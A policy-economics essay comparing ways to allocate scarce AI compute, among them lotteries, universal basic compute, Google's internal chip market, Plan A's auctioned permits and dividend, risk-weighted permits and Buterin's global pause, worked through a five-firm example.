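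The authority would therefore have to decide who counts as a firm. If it accepted only companies with a record of using compute, it would keep out newcomers as well as sham companies. It could instead favour applicants with little money. Kim and Lee's *Assigning Property Rights to Scarce Resources when Individual Wealth Levels are Observable* shows that giving priority to the poorest and allowing resale is more efficient than a plain lottery with resale. In the example, D, E and C would get all the units they could use and B would get the last 20. B would then buy E's units, for a total of $660 million. But a company with little cash may have a rich backer, as the FCC found when DISH financed two small bidders.

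Equal shares could also go to people instead of firms. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested "universal basic compute" on a podcast in May 2024, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024). Everyone would get a share of the compute behind GPT-7, a future model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He gave no further detail, according to TechSpot. In a later essay, he floated a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI's benefits may not be widely distributed* (2025). More recently, in remarks that Weeks quotes in a newsletter, Altman favoured collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else".

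An equal share of the world's AI compute would be only about 17 hours a year on one H100. Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, roughly one for every 500 people. A training run that used 100,000 H100s for 100 days would need the shares of about 14 million people, so brokers would have to collect them.

Most people would probably sell their shares. If citizens owned all 100 units in the example and sold them to the five firms, B, C and D would be as short of cash as in the auction. The total would again be $475 million, and citizens would receive the $400 million, much as they would if the government auctioned the units and paid out a dividend. Giving equal shares to people would spread the money widely, but it would not help D get more compute, as giving equal shares to firms would.

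### Google's internal market for chips

Google also has to ration chips, because its teams want more of them for training models than it has. Planners used to divide chips among business units and teams every three or six months, and a team whose needs changed had to negotiate for more. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Google now uses for several hundred thousand chips.

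Company administrators first give each business unit a market weight, which determines its share of the total buying power. The unit's own administrators then issue credits to its teams. If a unit has a weight of *W* and issues *C* credits an hour, each credit is worth *W/C*. A unit that issues twice as many credits halves the value of each one, so it can't increase its share by issuing more.

Teams put their jobs in order of priority, and an automated bidder decides how many credits to offer for each type of chip. A team can set a maximum price for a job. It may bid only as much as it could keep paying for two hours, which prevents sudden swings in the price. About once a minute, the system finds the price *p* at which demand equals supply. A team that needs *d* chips and bids *b* credits gets the smaller of

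*d* and *b/p*

Suppose there are 100 chips and three teams bid 60, 30 and 30 credits. The first needs 40 chips and the others need 60 each. At a price of 1 credit per chip, the first team gets its 40 and the others get 30 each. If Google then takes away half the chips to serve a surge of customers, the price rises to 2.4 credits, and the teams get 25, 12.5 and 12.5. Nobody has to negotiate over who gives up what. (In practice, business units also own some chips, which lowers the price their teams pay.)

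Sivan and colleagues compared two pools, each with hundreds of thousands of chips of the same type. Average occupancy was 93% in the market pool and 75% in the pool where planners assigned the chips. Opportunistic jobs, which had no priority and ran on chips that would otherwise have been idle, took up 5.67% of the market pool and 33.5% of the planner-assigned pool. Jobs with priority therefore filled about 87% of the market pool and 42% of the planner-assigned pool.

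The comparison wasn't randomised. The market suits jobs that can tolerate interruptions, and if the other pool had more jobs that couldn't, that difference, rather than prices, might explain part of the gap. A busy chip may also be doing work of little value. But when Google added new chips to both types of pool at the same time, use rose almost immediately in the market pool and lagged in the other. Google hadn't announced the new chips broadly, so teams seem to have noticed that they were cheap.

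Prices help because each team's need for chips varies over time. Suppose two teams share two chips, and one has urgent work on Monday while the other has urgent work on Tuesday. If they split the chips equally every day, each team has only one chip on its urgent day. If they get equal credits instead, each can buy the use of both chips on that day. This nearly doubles the value each team gets if its other work is worth little.

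Sivan and colleagues also prove that such a market is roughly fair over time. If a team pays at most *f* times the average price, it gets at least 1/*f* of its fair share. A team that always needed chips at busy times and paid 25% more than average would still get at least 80% of its fair share.

### Who would issue the credits?

Rival labs would be harder to govern this way than teams at Google, because Google has one owner, and when its managers disagree about which work is more valuable, someone above them can decide. Google's system also still depends on money, because business units pay real dollars for their market weight.

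Suppose a compute authority gave each of the five firms 20 credits that were good only for compute. D wouldn't have to compete with A's cash, but E would have no reason to save its credits. Each firm would buy 20 units, and the total would be $520 million, the same as for equal shares without resale. Officials could raise the total only by changing how they divided the credits, and their choice could produce anything from the worst total, $360 million, to the best, $680 million. The market would help each firm choose when to run its jobs and on which chips, but the officials who issued the credits would largely decide how much compute each firm got.

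Rivals might also abuse the rules. Google charges teams only for the chips they use, so a team could raise prices for everyone else at no cost to itself by requesting a huge job that was unlikely to start and would fail immediately if it did. Google's policies forbid its staff from deliberately disrupting others, but a conglomerate might do this to keep compute from a competitor. Charging firms for every chip they win, even those they don't use, would make this more expensive.

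Favouritism could be hard to see in such a system. Administrators can give one team more credits without taking any from another, which Sivan and colleagues consider an advantage, but the other teams still lose chips because the price rises. If all five firms had 20 credits each and officials gave A another 25, the price of a unit would rise from 1 credit to 1.25. A would get 36 units, and each of the others would fall from 20 to 16. D would still have its 20 credits and might not know why they bought less. An authority that used credits would therefore need to fix the total in advance and publish how many each firm received.

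## Permit schemes proposed for AI compute

Permit schemes proposed for AI compute tend to mix allocation methods. The government can allocate permits by auction, have officials decide how many each firm needs, and pay out the revenue in equal shares. An auction therefore doesn't rule out favouritism, because officials may still control another part of the scheme.

### Plan A's permits to build

AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation for governments, not a prediction of what they will do. In the scenario, the United States, China and other countries cap their production of compute and robots, and confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones that inspectors can monitor. Governments sell permits to build robots or compute "to the highest bidder", and companies can trade the permits freely (quoted in Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, *Redistributive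 Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, 2026).

Plan A's cap is loose by today's standards. It lets production grow fourfold each year, and the American limit in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario. Customers worldwide had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Labs under Plan A would compete for permission to expand, whereas the five firms in the example compete for half the compute they already use.

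A requirement for permits to build new machines presumably wouldn't apply to existing ones, so incumbents would in effect get free allowances for the machines they already own. That advantage would shrink quickly under a cap that grows this fast. If the total quadruples every year, a lab that starts with 60% of the compute and wins no permits would have 15% after one year and less than 4% after two. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, describe the limit as one doubling a year, in which case the lab would still have 15% after two years.

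New permits would go to whoever could pay for them, and a permit to build costs more at the start than a yearly allowance. A unit of compute for one year sold for $4 million when the five firms couldn't borrow. If a machine runs for five years and the yearly price stays the same, the permit to build it could cost up to $20 million, which is all the cash D (the start-up) has. D would then start with one unit instead of five and earn $9 million in its first year instead of $45 million, so it would grow much more slowly. But lenders might be more willing to lend, because a permit that lasts as long as the machine is better collateral. A holding limit would also matter more, because a conglomerate that outbid its rivals would keep them out for years.

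### The Citizen's Dividend

Most of the permit revenue goes to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". It starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*.

The first figure is consistent with the scenario's other numbers. America has about 270 million adults, so the dividend would cost some $12 trillion. The scenario puts the price of a robot permit at around $200,000. If robot numbers had quadrupled that year, 60 million of the 80 million robots would be new, and their permits would raise

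*60 million × $200,000 = $12 trillion*

Robots alone could therefore pay for the dividend, before the government sold any permits for compute.

The later figures need much more optimistic assumptions. The dividend grows 22-fold between 2032 and 2035, while American output in the scenario grows by a bit over 80% a year, or about sixfold overall. The dividend's share of output would therefore have to almost quadruple. *Plan A by AI 2040* forecasts growth of roughly 30% to 60% a year, and at those rates the share would have to rise even more.

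The United States also pays an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults outside the United States and China, which would cost $4.8 trillion a year. An American would still get nearly 40 times as much as a foreign recipient in 2032, and 100 times as much in 2035, when the foreign payment reaches $10,000.

A dividend would give every voter the same reason as a treasury to want a looser cap, up to the point where revenue peaks. In the five-firm auction with cash limits, the price stays at $4 million a unit as long as A, the conglomerate, wants more. If the government sold 135 units instead of 100, revenue would rise from $400 million to $540 million. With 150 units, the price would fall to $2.8 million and revenue to $420 million. A voter who cared only about the dividend would therefore want a cap of 135 units, even if anything over 100 was dangerous. Voters could also divide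 over jobs. *Plan A by AI 2040* describes some risk that Democrats would demand strict limits on robots to protect workers while Republicans demanded loose ones to create wealth.

### Dividing the total between countries

Before a government can sell permits, countries have to agree on how many each gets. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because equal limits per person would shrink China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has.

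For compute, the two countries' interests are reversed. If they divided a cap between themselves in proportion to the AI compute delivered to each since 2022, the United States would get about 88%, compared with about 19% if they divided it by population. They might agree to use existing stocks for both, which would protect America's lead in compute and China's in robots, but every other country would have reason to object.

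Smaller powers would receive some compute for joining the deal, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that defends the plan. AI Futures Project expects about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leading lab's compute by 2035. All five American labs in Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 already met that threshold, so much of the change would be in the companies' locations.

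A national share can help a small firm in the same way as a set-aside. Suppose D and the well-connected newcomer, E, are in a small country that gets 30 of the 100 units, and the other firms are in a large country that gets 70. Each country holds its own auction, and nobody can borrow.

| Firm | Units in a single auction | Units in two national auctions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 20 |
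| C | 10 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 15 |
| E | 0 | 15 |
| Total value ($ million) | 475 | 495 |
| Revenue ($ million) | 400 | 320 |

D gets three times as many units because the price in the small country is only $1.33 million. But E does equally well, since its only competitor is D. If companies could trade permits across borders, A would offer E almost $4 million for each one, and the small country would lose half its compute. A country that joined the deal in order to build its own AI industry would probably want to restrict such sales.

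In AI Futures Project's scenario, bargaining power also affects which research is legal. A training practice is banned everywhere if a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" considers it unsafe. A company could therefore hold permits and still be unable to use its compute as planned, because governments with more bargaining power had outweighed its own.

### A tax that leaves ownership concentrated

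Growiec and colleagues compare ways of sharing the gains from AI that could replace human labour. They conclude that Plan A's permits are equivalent to a tax on compute and robots combined with a basic income that rises with the revenue. Governments collect the money before a company builds anything, so the company would find the payment harder to evade than an ordinary tax on profits.

In their model, human work eventually earns almost nothing, and a person's income depends on how much capital that person owns. Suppose a tax takes a share *t* of everyone's capital income and the government divides the money equally. If the average capital income is 100 and a person's own is *k*, that person receives

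*(1 − t)k + 100t*

With a tax of 75%, someone who owns nothing receives 75, and someone who owns 100 times the average receives 2,575 instead of 10,000. The variance of incomes falls to (1 − *t*)², or one-sixteenth, of what it was, but the second person still owns 100 times the average amount of capital and controls what the companies do with it.

The permit price in the example is a tax of about this size. If all five firms can borrow, they earn $680 million from their compute and pay $500 million (74%) for it. But the burden is much less evenly spread than under a percentage tax, because every firm pays the same $5 million a unit. D pays 56% of what it earns from compute, B (the leading lab) pays 83% and C (the smaller lab) pays all of it. A firm that uses compute very well keeps a large profit, which makes its owners richer.

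Growiec and colleagues think "universal basic capital" would do more about ownership. It would give people rights to a share of capital income, and they could neither sell nor accumulate these rights. Growiec and colleagues expect owners who pay for a basic income to lobby for it to grow more slowly than their profits. Owners could put the same pressure on a Citizen's Dividend.

Their point about who receives the money is convincing. Their claim that ownership stays concentrated is weaker evidence about the auction, because the model doesn't specify how firms compete and assumes that inequality in capital ownership stays constant unless a policy changes it. The model can't be used to determine whether selling permits to the highest bidder would make compute more or less concentrated than it is today.

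### Would governments keep only the parts they liked?

Séb Krier, who works for an AI lab, objects that the Plan A scenario lets a small elite cap computing power and create "state-administered scarcity rents". He argues that governments were responsible for more of history's horrors than companies were, and that the plan's inspections would detect a country breaking the deal but wouldn't prevent a government from abusing its new powers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes these objections and rejects most of them.

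They reply that Plan A would spread power among more companies and countries than the present race would. Developers would have to publish their research, so outsiders could check why regulators had banned something. The American president can already use the Defense Production Act to take over a company, or export controls to block its models. In the comments, one author calls cap and trade the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate compute. The same author concedes that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, which is a drawback for anyone who expects them to handle it badly.

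The paper is right that every binding cap creates scarcity rents and that an auction gives officials less say over who gets them than assignment does. Its argument about existing powers is less persuasive. As a commenter notes, a president who tried to take over a lab today would use up a lot of political capital and might lose in court. A permit authority, by contrast, could put pressure on companies through routine decisions, such as where to draw an economic zone or what counts as a robot.

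Other critics doubt that governments would adopt the whole plan. They argue that for almost any plan that slows AI and spreads power, a similar plan would slow AI just as much but let the people in charge keep the power, and that those people would choose the second. Astral Codex Ten similarly concedes that a government could ban new open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) and leave out the requirement to publish algorithms, which is meant to compensate for the ban. A co-author of the scenario has answered that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments, some of them democracies, is far less bad than a single dictator.

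A government could dismantle the permit scheme in the same way, by keeping the cap and giving the permits to its friends. The dividend offers some protection, because citizens would notice if a $45,000 annual payment stopped and would probably blame whoever stopped it, while few would notice if a lab stopped publishing its algorithms.

### Fewer permits for safer developers

In a February 2026 World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes capping only the compute used in "high-stakes" training runs. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Independent evaluations would inform a "risk multiplier" for each developer, so that developers with good safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules. The revenue could pay for audits and safety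 evaluations in countries that can't afford their own.

Suppose the multipliers, which Christoph doesn't fix, range from 0.8 for the safest developers to 1.5 for the riskiest. A developer with multiplier *m* needs *mx* permits to use *x* units of compute. At $4 million a permit, the permits for one unit of compute cost the safest developer $3.2 million and the riskiest $6 million. A developer that earns *v* from each unit will pay at most *v/m* for a permit.

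In the five-firm example, suppose the authority sells 100 permits, all the firms can borrow, and every firm except B has a multiplier of 1. B's grade then determines most of its profit:

| B's multiplier | Most B will pay for a permit ($ million) | Price of a permit ($ million) | B's profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 5 | 120 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

B would spend up to $120 million a year to get the best grade instead of the worst. C and D would each gain $30 million if B got the worst grade, because permit prices would fall, so they would have reason to send the evaluators evidence against B. An official who sets multipliers would therefore have much of the power of an official who assigns compute, even though the permits are auctioned. The "assistance factor" that Bornstein and Bedi propose for each company would give officials similar power.

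The range of the multipliers limits this power. The riskiest developer pays 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9, times as much per unit as the safest, so officials can reverse the order of two firms only if one earns less than 1.9 times as much per unit as the other. B earns 1.5 times as much as A, so officials could put A ahead of B. A earns twice as much as E, so they couldn't put E ahead of A even by giving E the best grade and A the worst. Under administrative assignment, however, E could win 20 units through its connections.

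If the grades are accurate, the discretion is useful. At a permit price of *p*, the multiplier adds *(m − 1)p* to the cost of a unit, so B pays for harm of *h* per unit when

*m = 1 + h/p*

If harm is $3 million a unit, as in the earlier example, and *p* is $4 million, the right multiplier is 1.75. If *p* fell to $2 million, the right multiplier would be 2.5. A fixed multiplier therefore penalises risk least when permits are cheap, and officials would have to keep changing the multiplier as the price moved. A fee of $3 million for each unit B used wouldn't have this problem.

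Officials could also loosen the cap without announcing it, by grading developers generously. A hundred permits allow 67 units of compute if every developer has the worst grade, and 125 if every developer has the best. An authority under pressure from industry could therefore let compute nearly double, unless the law adjusted the number of permits to compensate.

Evaluations may also favour large firms. Suppose an evaluation costs $5 million and lowers a firm's multiplier from 1 to 0.8. At $4 million a permit, A saves $52 million on its 65 units. D has only $15 million left after paying for the evaluation, enough for 4.7 units rather than the 5 it could have bought without one. The authority could pay for evaluations from the auction revenue, but a newcomer would still lack the record of safe behaviour that an established lab could show.

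Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their work into smaller runs to stay below the threshold, and that governments might use the monitoring to spy on private companies. The article compares the multipliers to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans. Those rules are a reasonable precedent, but bank regulators can check their risk weights against a long record of defaults, and there is no comparable record of disasters caused by AI models.

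### A pause with no applicants

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a way to limit compute without permits in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). Governments would prepare to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two, in case AI became too dangerous to continue. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three international bodies all approved it each week. The same approval would work for every machine, so the bodies could only allow all machines to run or none. Buterin prefers making developers and users legally liable for harm, and suggests limiting compute only if liability isn't enough.

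Nobody could apply for an exception during the pause, so lobbying for one would be pointless. According to Astral Codex Ten, either the United States or China would eventually be able to halt Plan A's chips. If either government could halt individual machines, it could stop a single lab regardless of the lab's permits. Buterin's design would make it impossible to stop only one lab.

A pause that treats every machine alike still affects firms differently. If a pause cut each of the five firms' compute by 90%, A would keep 10 units, B 6, C 3 and D 1. This is grandfathering with a reduction factor of 0.1 and no resale. Together the firms would earn $100 million a year, whereas D could earn $180 million with all 20 units. D's earnings would drop from $90 million to $9 million, and with $20 million in cash it might not survive. A could wait for the pause to end, and perhaps buy D cheaply in the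 meantime.

The cut wouldn't be proportional in practice, because consumer machines would keep running. This would help firms with small jobs, but it wouldn't let a large lab carry on as before. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of a frontier model's scale, and cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

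The schemes leave officials with very different decisions to make:

| | Plan A | Christoph's permits | Buterin's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First allocation | Auction of permits to build | Auction, with more permits needed for riskier developers | The same switch for all industrial machines |
| Resale | Yes | Yes | Nothing to sell |
| Use of revenue | Mostly a dividend for American adults | Audits and safety evaluations in poorer countries | No revenue |
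| Entrants | Must outbid others, but can use published research | Must outbid others, without a safety record | Can't run new industrial machines |
| Officials' discretion | National caps, zones, definitions, research bans | Which runs count, each developer's multiplier | Timing, what counts as industrial |

Discretion over timing could still be valuable to a particular firm. A lab that had just finished training the best model in the world would want the pause to start at once, while a rival halfway through a training run would want it delayed by a few months. Since all three bodies must approve, any one of them could start the pause by refusing, so a lab that wanted it to start would need to persuade only one.

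The all-or-nothing switch also affects a hospital's AI system and a dangerous experiment alike. Officials could exempt hospitals only by letting them use hardware without the switch, and they would have to decide this when the machines were built, before the pause. Companies would then have a reason to claim that their data centres served hospitals, and officials would again have to choose among applicants.
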